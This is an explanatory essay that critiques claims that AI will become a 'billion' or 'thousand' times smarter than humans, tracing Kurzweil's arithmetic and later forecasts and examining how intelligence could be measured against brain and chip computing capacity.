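# How far AI capability can grow beyond human capability, and what "a billion times more powerful" would mean

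## Where the "billion times" claim comes from

The claim that artificial intelligence will become a billion times more powerful than human intelligence goes back to the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set 2045 as the date of "the Singularity", his name for a profound and disruptive change in human capability. He wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year "will be one billion times more powerful than ..." Investors and technology executives have since repeated the figure or replaced it with ten thousand, a thousand or ten. Kurzweil gave arithmetic that anyone can redo, but most of the later figures come without a calculation.

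Compute is the amount of calculation used to make or run an AI system. Engineers usually count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and give a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training a model takes compute because a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model does well on a huge stock of examples and exercises. Running the trained model takes more compute for each question or task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare models with one another or with people. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a billion is nine orders of magnitude.

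Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is far more capable than humans on nearly all of them, but writers differ about whom it must outperform. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) collected several versions. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of a machine that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever." A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark of MIT gave the example of a group of AIs that are collectively smarter than all eight billion people combined. If one simply adds people up, the standard for outperforming everyone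 combined is eight billion times higher than for outperforming one person, so a multiple of "human intelligence" is ambiguous unless it specifies which is meant.

### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Kurzweil added people up. His unit was the calculation per second (cps), looser than FLOP/s but close enough for an argument that runs in powers of ten. The reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a research group that studies AI forecasts, follows the book page by page. With the intermediate sums written out, it goes like this:

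1. A computer needs about 10¹⁶ cps to do the work of one human brain. Kurzweil took parts of the nervous system whose work engineers could already imitate in software, such as the retina's detection of edges and movement, and scaled up by each part's share of the whole. That gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and he rounded up to be careful.
2. There are about 10¹⁰ people (also rounded up), so all human brains together come to 10²⁶ cps.
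3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps of computing hardware.
4. The world will by then spend $10¹² a year on computing. That is 10⁹ lots of $1,000, and it buys 10³⁵ cps.
5. Divide 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ and the answer is 10⁹, one billion.

Kurzweil's "billion times" compares one year's output of the world's computer industry with the raw processing power of all living people. In his numbers, a $1,000 computer of the mid-2040s has the processing power of ten billion human brains, roughly all of humanity. A year's budget of a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much, equivalent to 10¹⁹ brains. The calculation doesn't estimate how intelligent any single machine would be, or describe one a billion times as powerful as a person.

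The result is sensitive to the estimate of computation per brain. Kurzweil's appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, also gives 10¹⁹ cps for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. That estimate raises humanity's total to 10²⁹ cps and reduces the multiple from a billion to a million. Kurzweil also mentions estimates a hundred times lower than 10¹⁶ cps, which would raise the multiple to a hundred billion.

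The date is also softer than it looks. In the appendix Kurzweil fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers, in which S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

In the appendix's model, the growth rate increases over time. The curve reaches 10²⁶ in 2049, four years after the date Kurzweil set for the Singularity. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, at which the same trillion-dollar budget buys roughly 24 million times the computing capacity of all human brains. The chapter's figure for 2045 is therefore about forty times the appendix's.

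Kurzweil had a fair but limited answer to objections of this sort. When a quantity grows very fast, a large error in the level it must reach changes the predicted date only slightly. He calculated that underestimating the brain by a factor of a billion would delay the Singularity by only about twenty-one years.

But that defence holds only if the acceleration continues. In the chapter, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings in about fourteen years, or one every five or six months. In 2005 Kurzweil put the actual pace at about one doubling a year. At that pace a billionfold increase takes thirty years, so $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ cps until the early 2060s.

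Kurzweil has also used the same multiple for a different comparison, which adds to the confusion. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that computers would be "a billion times more powerful again" in 25 years. He was comparing them with the computers of the time, not with human brains.

### Objections to the calculation

AI Impacts found several gaps in Kurzweil's argument. One is that he compares the hardware produced in a year with all the brains that exist. A proper comparison would use all the computers in service that year, or the calculation they actually do. AI Impacts thought this made little difference if hardware lasts only a few years. Kurzweil's growth rate makes the difference even smaller, because if output quadruples every year, the latest year's production is three quarters of all the computing capacity ever built.

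The gap in the argument about software matters more. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, and he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling each year and that working models soon followed the data, so there would be effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts pointed out that this argument has software developing "fast" in some sense but gives no measure of its pace, either in years or relative to hardware. The AI systems of 2026 came from training on enormous bodies of data, with little help from brain scans. Kurzweil was wrong about the route but much closer on when capable software would arrive, and his timing was better than that of critics who in 2005 expected it to take a century.

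AI Impacts also could not see why a billion should be the threshold. On Kurzweil's figures, the new hardware produced each year matches the computing power of all human brains combined by the early 2030s. He said this would not be the Singularity because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. But if adding that much hardware every year isn't disruptive, it is hard to say why the threshold should be a billion times as much. AI Impacts allowed that the number might work as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened.

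Kurzweil's inference from hardware to intelligence has a related weakness. He lists real advantages of machines, such as remembering accurately, sharing skills with each other and being able to run at full capacity all the time. But as AI Impacts noted, having some advantages does not make a machine better overall. Even a machine that is better overall may not necessarily be better in proportion to its processing speed. Kurzweil used "intelligence" for both the hardware and what it can accomplish, but a forecast of hardware can be used to predict what it will accomplish only to the extent that the two are linked.

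### From "more powerful" to "smarter"

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, probably did the most to bring the "billion times" claim to a general audience. His publisher, Pan Macmillan, advertises his book *Scary Smart* by saying that by 2049 AI will be "a billion times more intelligent than humans." In a 2022 webcast, transcribed in Walker & Dunlop's *Mo Gawdat*, he credited the forecast to Kurzweil, with a date of 2045, and gave 2049 as his own date. Kurzweil's appendix also includes 2049, which may or may not be where Gawdat got it. Gawdat compared the gap between AI and humans to the gap between Einstein and a fly.

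By then, "more powerful" had become "smarter", a year's production of hardware had become "the machines", and "all human intelligence" had become "us", which could mean everyone together or each person individually. Gawdat's stated method was Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which covers only the exponential improvement of information technology. The comparison between Einstein and a fly is vivid, but it isn't a measurement, because nobody has a scale that scores both.

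In January 2022 the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* ran an article on Gawdat's predictions, where the comparison was now with "the human brain", in the singular. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI, replied in a 2022 blog post, *Superintelligence*. He wrote that AI researchers had no consensus about the future pace of progress and that "there is also no scientific basis for making such predictions." Research can stall for decades, as the attempt to unify the forces of physics has, or leap ahead after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning. He argued that people should be warier of such forecasts the more precise they seem.

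Bengio saw no reason why people could not build AI at least as smart as themselves, since the brain is a complex machine and proves that its level of intelligence is possible. He was also confident that smarter-than-human AI was possible, because machines could avoid some human biases and would have more data and memory. But he called AI *wildly* more intelligent than people "far from certain", because many computational problems run into an exponential wall, where each small increase in the size of the problem multiplies the work needed to solve it, and because nobody had yet discovered the limits of intelligence. These are reasons to doubt that the gap could be vast, but they fall well short of showing that it couldn't be. His complaint about false precision applies fully to the "billion times" figure.

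### Son's ten thousand and Wang's thousand

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has been predicting for almost a decade how many times more capable than humans AI will become, but his figures are inconsistent.

In 2017 SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that within thirty years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's, according to Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*. IQ ranks people against one another and has no true zero, so multiplying it has no meaning. In October 2023 he forecast that AGI would arrive within ten years and be ten times more intelligent than all humans combined (CNN, 2023).

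Then, in June 2024, SoftBank's CEO described superintelligence to the company's shareholders. Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) reported him as saying it would exceed "human capabilities" by a factor of 10,000. *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) reported the claim as 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person. Quartz reported from the same meeting that he now expected AGI to be only one to ten times smarter than humans.

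If we add people up the way Kurzweil did, ten times all of humanity is about eighty billion times one person. So if the 10,000 refers to an individual, the AGI that Son forecast in 2023 would exceed the superintelligence he forecast in 2024 by a factor of about eight million. Son presumably did not mean that. More likely, he used ten to mean "somewhat" and 10,000 to mean "enormously".

He still uses 10,000 as a definition. At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2026, he again described superintelligence as 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son*. But when a podcast host at the investment firm Blackstone asked him about the figure that October, he said AI would without question become a thousand times smarter, however one defined it, according to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview.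 This tenfold drop matters much less for a definition than it would for an estimate.

Son came closest to describing a mechanism in a CNBC interview that same year. He said that AI would build OpenAI's next model, which would build the one after, until models were "exponentially smarter than all of us", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner*. This is an argument that AI will improve rapidly, but it doesn't point to 10,000 or any other specific number. SoftBank is also OpenAI's second-largest investor, so Son has a financial interest in people believing him.

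In a long post on 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field." The sentence was widely repeated, and it appears in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had just announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Common Dreams read Wang's post as a reaction to that announcement.

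That sentence is about control. The thousand describes a hypothetical machine, and Wang gave no unit, date or derivation for it. He did argue elsewhere in the post that AI would overtake the best humans, and *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out his reasoning. By December 2024, models could solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for gifted school students. Those problems demand more raw intellect than most engineers or business people need in a day's work. Gaps in specialist knowledge, context and practical execution held the models back, and two years of progress on those had produced strong coding and cybersecurity skills. In Wang's view, the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation."

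The argument that machines will pass people in most fields is serious, and the models' record in mathematics is strong evidence for the part about raw intellect. But the argument gives no reason to think machines will end up a thousand times as capable as people rather than twice as capable.

### What the number could count

A multiple of human ability could refer to at least five things, and a billion is a sensible number for some of them only.

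- Hardware. This was Kurzweil's quantity. One can count the operations per second that the world's computers perform and divide by an estimate for brains, so a billion has a clear meaning here, whatever one thinks of the estimate or of the electricity that 10³⁵ operations per second would draw.
- Speed. Kurzweil put the connections between neurons at about 200 operations a second, at least a million times slower than electronics. A mind that ran a million times faster would finish a year's thinking in about half a minute. It might still fail at every problem that the slower mind could never solve.
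- Copies. A company that has trained one model can run many instances of it at once. A billion instances of a human-level model would be a billion times one worker by headcount, with no single instance any cleverer than the worker.
- Test scores. Most benchmarks have a top mark. If a person gets half the questions right, the best possible machine scores twice as much, so a factor of a billion cannot show up on such a test however capable the machine is.
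- Effects in the world, such as diseases cured, theorems proved or money earned. Wang's prediction that AI will become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field" belongs here. These effects are what most people care about, and they depend on laboratories, materials and other people's cooperation as well as on intelligence.

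## Why "times smarter" has no agreed meaning

We can count processors, copies of a program or dollars earned, and say that one total is a thousand times another. Intelligence tests also produce numbers, but those numbers don't allow all the same arithmetic. In particular, dividing one score by another usually doesn't give a meaningful ratio.

### Scales and their zeros

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how freely one can relabel them without losing information. Three of the types matter for comparing minds:

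- An ordinal scale gives only an order. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which, and any other rising series of numbers would do as well.
- An interval scale also has equal steps. Celsius is one. Multiply every reading by 1.8 and add 32, and the result is Fahrenheit, with every comparison between gaps intact.
- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, where there is none of the thing at all. Length, counts and temperature in kelvins are examples. The only free choice left is the size of the unit.

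A claim about a quantity is meaningful only if it stays true under every relabelling that the scale allows. If one day is 10°C and another is 20°C, the ratio of their temperatures is 2 in Celsius. In Fahrenheit the same days are 50 and 68 degrees, a ratio of 1.36, and in kelvins they are about 283 and 293, a ratio of 1.035. The first two ratios depend on an arbitrary choice of zero, so only the third measures how much hotter the second day is.

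Temperature scales did not start out with a true zero. Early instruments, called thermoscopes, could show that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits the chemist Joseph Black's work, around 1760, with making it possible to distinguish thermoscopes from thermometers, and proposes temperature as the model for thinking about mental attributes. On that model, intelligence might one day get a proper unit. But temperature got its absolute zero from a theory of what heat is, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

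### What an IQ of 1,600 would mean

Forecasters often multiply IQ as if it were a quantity, but the ratio between two scores depends on the scale the test designers chose. They fit people's ranks to a bell curve, then set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. A person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average and ahead of about 98% of people. If the designers had chosen 500 and 100 instead, the same person would score 700, which is 40% above average rather than 30%.

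IQ points may not even measure equal steps in intelligence. The gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 because the test's designers used a bell curve, and nobody has checked that the two gaps are equal amounts of intelligence. In a table of Stevens's scale types, *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw test scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark.

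Mo Gawdat, who popularised the "billion times" figure, multiplied IQ on the podcast *Young and Profiting* in 2023. He put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and said that GPT-4, the model then behind its paid version, was ten times smarter than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He said that if the pattern repeated twice, an AI would have an IQ of 1,500 within two years, but two repeats would give 15,500. Applying the same rule backwards gives GPT-3.5 an IQ of about 15, more than five standard deviations below the average person, although GPT-3.5 could write essays and working computer programs.

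Pressman reported that Masayoshi Son forecast a thousandfold IQ in his Barcelona speech, which would be an IQ of 100,000. The Japan Times (2017) reported the forecast from the same speech as a chip with an IQ of 10,000. Readers could not picture what either number describes.

Some versions of Gawdat's forecast use an IQ of 1,600, which is exactly 100 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²¹⁷⁴ would score that high. The top scorer among eight billion people should get around 195. An IQ is a position in a population, so a number beyond the population's range doesn't describe a position. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, raised another objection by imagining an AI with an IQ of 6,455. It might have special-purpose algorithms that make it superhumanly good at IQ questions and not much else. In people, a high score is evidence of wider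 abilities only because the two tend to go together.

### Elo ratings and the odds of winning

Games do better, because there is something definite to count. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected odds:

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating)/400)

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. Since a billion is 10⁹, odds of a billion to one need a gap of 9 × 400 = 3,600 points. (Elo counts a draw as half a win, so strictly these are odds in points scored.)

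Elo ratings form an interval scale. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 2,800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1,400. The higher-rated player is favored by about 3,200 to 1. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. The odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. Strength has a true zero, a player who always loses, so "a billion times as strong" has an exact meaning.

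The choice between the two scales also changes how progress looks. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its strength grows exponentially, by a third every year. It would take 72 years to become a billion times as strong. Ord points out that people often describe chess programs as improving only linearly, when they could equally well call the same progress exponential. He finds the same ambiguity in overall measures of AI progress, where a curve can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another. Two popular measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score built from many benchmarks) and the time horizon (the length of task a model can finish), produce such a pair of differently shaped curves.

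Even a true ratio of strengths applies only to a particular contest. A player who wins 60% of single points has odds of 1.5 to 1. In a match over 101 points, the same player wins nearly 50 times for every loss, and a longer match would increase the odds further, although the difference in skill is the same. In other contests the advantage can disappear. Any attentive adult can draw with a perfect player at noughts and crosses, so the best possible machine has even odds against that adult, however intelligent it is. A thousandfold advantage at chess also gives no unit for measuring advantages in medicine or law.

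### A universal score and its maximum

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to define intelligence for any agent and any kind of task. Both are also among the writers of a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which uses their definition to ground its discussion of superintelligence. The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

and its parts are these:

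- π is the agent, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions given everything it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, a little world that responds to the agent's actions and pays out rewards. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
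- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much.

An agent therefore scores well by earning rewards across a huge range of situations, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. With the standard way of coding programs, the weights add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1.

A theoretical agent called AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, and it gives simpler environments higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, allowing for what it will learn along the way, so it explores only when it expects the information to increase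 that total. A specialist can beat AIXI in a particular environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average.

AIXI is a limit that no machine can reach, because no computer can run it or even calculate the score exactly. Genewein and colleagues note that programs can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more compute, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal gain in score.

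For "times smarter", the important thing about this score is that it has a maximum. If a human scores h, no machine can score more than 1, and therefore

machine's score ÷ human's score ≤ 1/h

A human score of 0.2 would leave room for a machine at most five times as intelligent. A billionfold advantage would require people to score below one billionth, and even very limited ability would exceed that. Suppose a person could earn half the available reward in a single environment that takes 20 bits to describe. That alone would add 2⁻²¹ to the person's score and limit the machine's advantage to a factor of about two million.

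That calculation, though, depends on the programming language used to measure K. Theorists often treat the choice as harmless because a fixed-length interpreter can translate any such language into any other. But an interpreter of only 30 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion, and real interpreters are far longer. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong test for systems that have to be useful in ours. The formula is a serious attempt to define general intelligence, but it can't be used to calculate how far people are from the maximum score.

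The same cap applies to an exam or any other score with a top mark, but counting failures instead of successes removes it. Ord uses the example of mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate equipment. As a system approaches perfect reliability, this figure goes to infinity, while the percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100. If a person makes one mistake in every hundred tasks and a machine makes one in every hundred billion, the machine is a billion times better by the interval between mistakes but only about 1% better by the share of tasks done correctly. The first figure matters when choosing a controller for a nuclear reactor, but not when looking for restaurant recommendations.

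### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that such scores measure the wrong thing. In Ord's summary, intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of capabilities efficiently, so we should measure capability per unit of input. The inputs include training data, compute and any knowledge the system started with.

Chollet's definition can reverse a ranking. Suppose a person becomes an expert at a new card game after 1,000 hands, and a program reaches the same level after ten million. They are equally good at the game, but if efficiency is measured by the number of hands played, the person is 10,000 times as efficient by Chollet's standard. Ord lists learning from few examples among the skills an AI might still lack even if it could do a benchmark's tasks perfectly at any length. A machine could be far more capable than people but less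 intelligent as Chollet defines it.

A count of hands has a true zero, which gives this definition an advantage over IQ. But it is hard to decide what else to count. The person starts with a brain shaped by evolution and a childhood of other games, while the program starts with whatever its designers built in. There is no obviously correct way to convert between hands, electricity and evolutionary history.

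Data efficiency also has a ceiling. Averaged over all computable environments, AIXI's prediction method has the lowest possible prediction error for the data it has seen, and Genewein and colleagues treat this as a limit for any intelligent system. Simple tasks can leave little room for improvement. If a person learns a new kind of puzzle from three examples, a better learner might need one, a threefold improvement. Skills that take people ten thousand hours to learn leave much more room.

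### One dimension or many

All of this assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denied this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence combines many kinds of thinking, so minds can't be ranked on a single scale. It is hard, for example, to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways.

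For example, one hypothetical mind might score 9 for memory and 3 for reasoning, while another scores 3 and 6. Adding the scores puts the first mind ahead by 12 to 9, but counting reasoning three times puts the second ahead by 21 to 18. Until someone decides how much reasoning counts relative to memory, we can't rank the two minds, let alone say how many times smarter one is.

Measurements of AI models partly support Kelly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced the single score with 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other minds. They used a language model to rate how much of each ability 16,108 test questions demanded, then built ability profiles for 15 models. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail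 a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its strong third ability can't make up for that. Predictions based on the demand ratings were more accurate than those from the other methods they tried, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. The abilities also improved for different reasons. Larger models knew more, while models trained to reason step by step gained mainly in reasoning and, more surprisingly, in social understanding.

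On the other hand, the scales were moderately correlated. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of AI models, so it makes some sense to rank people against people or models against models. Ranking people and models together is less reliable, because abilities that go together in people don't always go together in machines.

A second objection, which would hold even if there were only one ability, is that test scores can rank models without showing how far apart they are. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a mathematics test. The gaps are equal in marks, but the last twenty questions may be much harder than the twenty before, and any scale of ability that keeps the models in the same order would fit the results equally well. A graph of AI capability therefore has no good vertical axis. Measuring outcomes doesn't solve the problem.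 A bestselling novelist may sell ten thousand times as many books as a colleague whose vocabulary is about the same size, and the difference in their talent could be called tiny or enormous depending on whether one compares vocabulary or sales.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, accept much of this. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that intelligence isn't one quantity and that more hardware doesn't always produce more of it. But animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees, as the moon landings show. A machine could likewise outclass people despite having limits and odd weaknesses.

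This reply works against Kelly's conclusion. One mind far surpasses another if it does better at nearly everything that matters to the outcome, and judging that requires no common unit. Squirrels' memory for acorns has not helped them much in their dealings with us. The chimpanzee comparison can't establish that a gap of that size will open up between machines and people, or how long it would take. Part of the human lead also comes from many generations of shared knowledge rather than from individual brains, so that lead is an imperfect guide to what a better brain achieves alone.

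Kelly also asked why humans might not already be at or near the maximum, and held that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones. Both arguments are much less convincing now. Genewein and colleagues credit frontier AI models with recent achievements such as proving that solutions of a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Kelly's case against measuring intelligence with a single number is still sound.

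### Exchange rates

People, hours and dollars do have true zeros. We can choose a task and a standard of success, then ask how many people, how much time or how much money it would take to match the machine's result. The answer is an exchange rate that holds only for that task.

By some of these rates, computers passed a billion times human speed long ago. A person with pencil and paper needs perhaps five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and an ordinary laptop does more than a billion such multiplications a second. The laptop is therefore at least three hundred billion times as fast at this task, but nobody considers it a superintelligence.

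Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts may use only technology available in 2010. Without some such restriction, people could match any machine by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer, so the comparison has to specify the date of the experts' technology as well as the number of experts.

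Even for one task, an AI system's advantage over humans can vary widely depending on whether it is measured in people, time or money. In an invented example, a company wants to convert a large program into another language. A team of 20 engineers would take 50 weeks at $4,000 per engineer per week, for a total of $4 million. An AI system does the job to the same standard in two weeks, using $400,000 of computing. It is 25 times as fast as the team, at one-tenth of the cost.

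How many people it equals is harder to say. To finish in two weeks, the engineers would have to work 25 times as fast as the original team. If the work divided perfectly, 500 of them could do it. But people in large teams duplicate work and wait for one another. Economists allow for this by making the rate of progress proportional to Lᵡ, where L is the number of workers and the exponent χ is at most 1. The number of engineers needed is then

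20 × 25^(1/χ)

which is 500 when χ is 1 and 12,500 when χ is one half. The system is "worth" 20 people if the company can wait a year and somewhere between 500 and 12,500 if it can't. On some jobs no number of people would be enough, because certain steps have to follow others.

The deadline also changes the ratio measured in money. Hiring 12,500 engineers for two weeks would cost $100 million, so for a company in a hurry the system is 250 times as cheap, not 10. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that pace, the same job would cost $25,000 after two years. For a company in no hurry, the system's cost advantage would grow from 10 times to 160 times, even though the system and the work stayed the same.

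## Brains, computers and the physical limits of computing

Operations per second, watts and bits all have true zeros, so it makes sense to divide a computer's figure by a brain's. The ratios vary widely. Machines send signals about two million times faster than nerves do, while a language model may train on a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears.

### How much computing a brain does

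Brains don't work in FLOP, so nobody can look up a brain's speed as one would a chip's. A more tractable question is how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer, given the right software, to do every mental task that a brain can do. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The one he trusted most starts from the brain's wiring:

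1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An electrical spike arrives at the average synapse between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second.
3. At its simplest, each arrival raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. Allowing up to 100 FLOP covers more complicated responses and the changes in synapses that make up learning.
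4. Multiplying gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The spike rate in step 2 is much lower than in many older estimates, including Kurzweil's, which used 200 a second. Spikes use energy, and one calculation that Carlsmith cites found that an average of 1.8 per neuron per second would require more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Another method, which Kurzweil also used, scales up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's work takes about 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, depending on whether the scaling is by weight, neurons or synapses. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computing, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gave these results less weight, because the retina is unusual tissue and the networks may be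 inefficient. He also made a rough estimate of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ from image-recognition software.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Saying that an amount of computation is enough is a weaker claim than saying it is equivalent to the brain's. He compares this to studying a steel bridge in order to build a brick one, which may show how many bricks would be enough but not the smallest number that would.

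Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guessed are precise enough for this purpose. One chip matches two brains on his central estimate. Across his main range, it could match anywhere from a fiftieth of a brain to 200 brains.

Kurzweil forecast that by about 2020, $1,000 would buy as much computing as a brain performs, which he estimated at 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Carlsmith lists a leading data-centre chip of that year at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $10,000, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³. By his own estimate of the brain, Kurzweil was too optimistic by a factor of a thousand, or ten years at his rate of one doubling a year. His forecast came true on time only if the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range for the brain is correct.

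### All the chips and all the brains

The research group Epoch AI adds up the AI chips that the main manufacturers have sold. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, measured by peak 8-bit operations. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also from Epoch, found that capacity measured this way recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total at the end of 2026 would be about 40 million H100-equivalents, or 8 × 10²² operations a second.

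If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The world's AI chips have about 1% of that computing power, equal to 80 million brains. If a brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chips already match all eight billion. If it performs 10¹⁷, they match 800,000. Estimates of the brain's computing power are far more uncertain than estimates of chip sales.

Peak operations are also an imperfect measure of useful work, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch has a second index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on this index, says that in a test with a real model, one of Nvidia's newest systems delivered about half the throughput the index predicted.

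### Speed, energy and memory

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at 200 million metres a second, two million times as fast. Switching rates differ even more. An H100 chip runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, while the average neuron fires at most about once a second. That is a factor of a billion, but it compares a chip's clock with a neuron's average activity. Neurons can fire hundreds of times a second in short bursts, which cuts the ratio to a few million. The brain also makes up for its slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once.

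The brain is probably more energy-efficient than an AI chip. It runs on about 20 watts and an H100 chip on 700, so one chip uses as much power as 35 brains. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it gets about 17 times as much computing from each joule as the chip does. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chip would be about six times as efficient as the brain, and at 10¹⁷, the brain would be more than a thousand times as efficient as the chip. All human brains together use about 160 gigawatts. The AI chips that Epoch AI counted in January would draw just over 10 gigawatts, before cooling and other overheads.

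Memory is harder to compare. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse's strength can store at least 4.7 bits, which would give a brain 60 to 600 terabytes. Other evidence points to a quarter of a bit per synapse, or only a few terabytes. A rack of ordinary hard disks can hold even 600 terabytes, but a chip can't compute quickly with data on a disk. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 60 to 600 terabytes would take 700 to 7,000 H100s. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program rebuilt the simulated anatomy at every time step.

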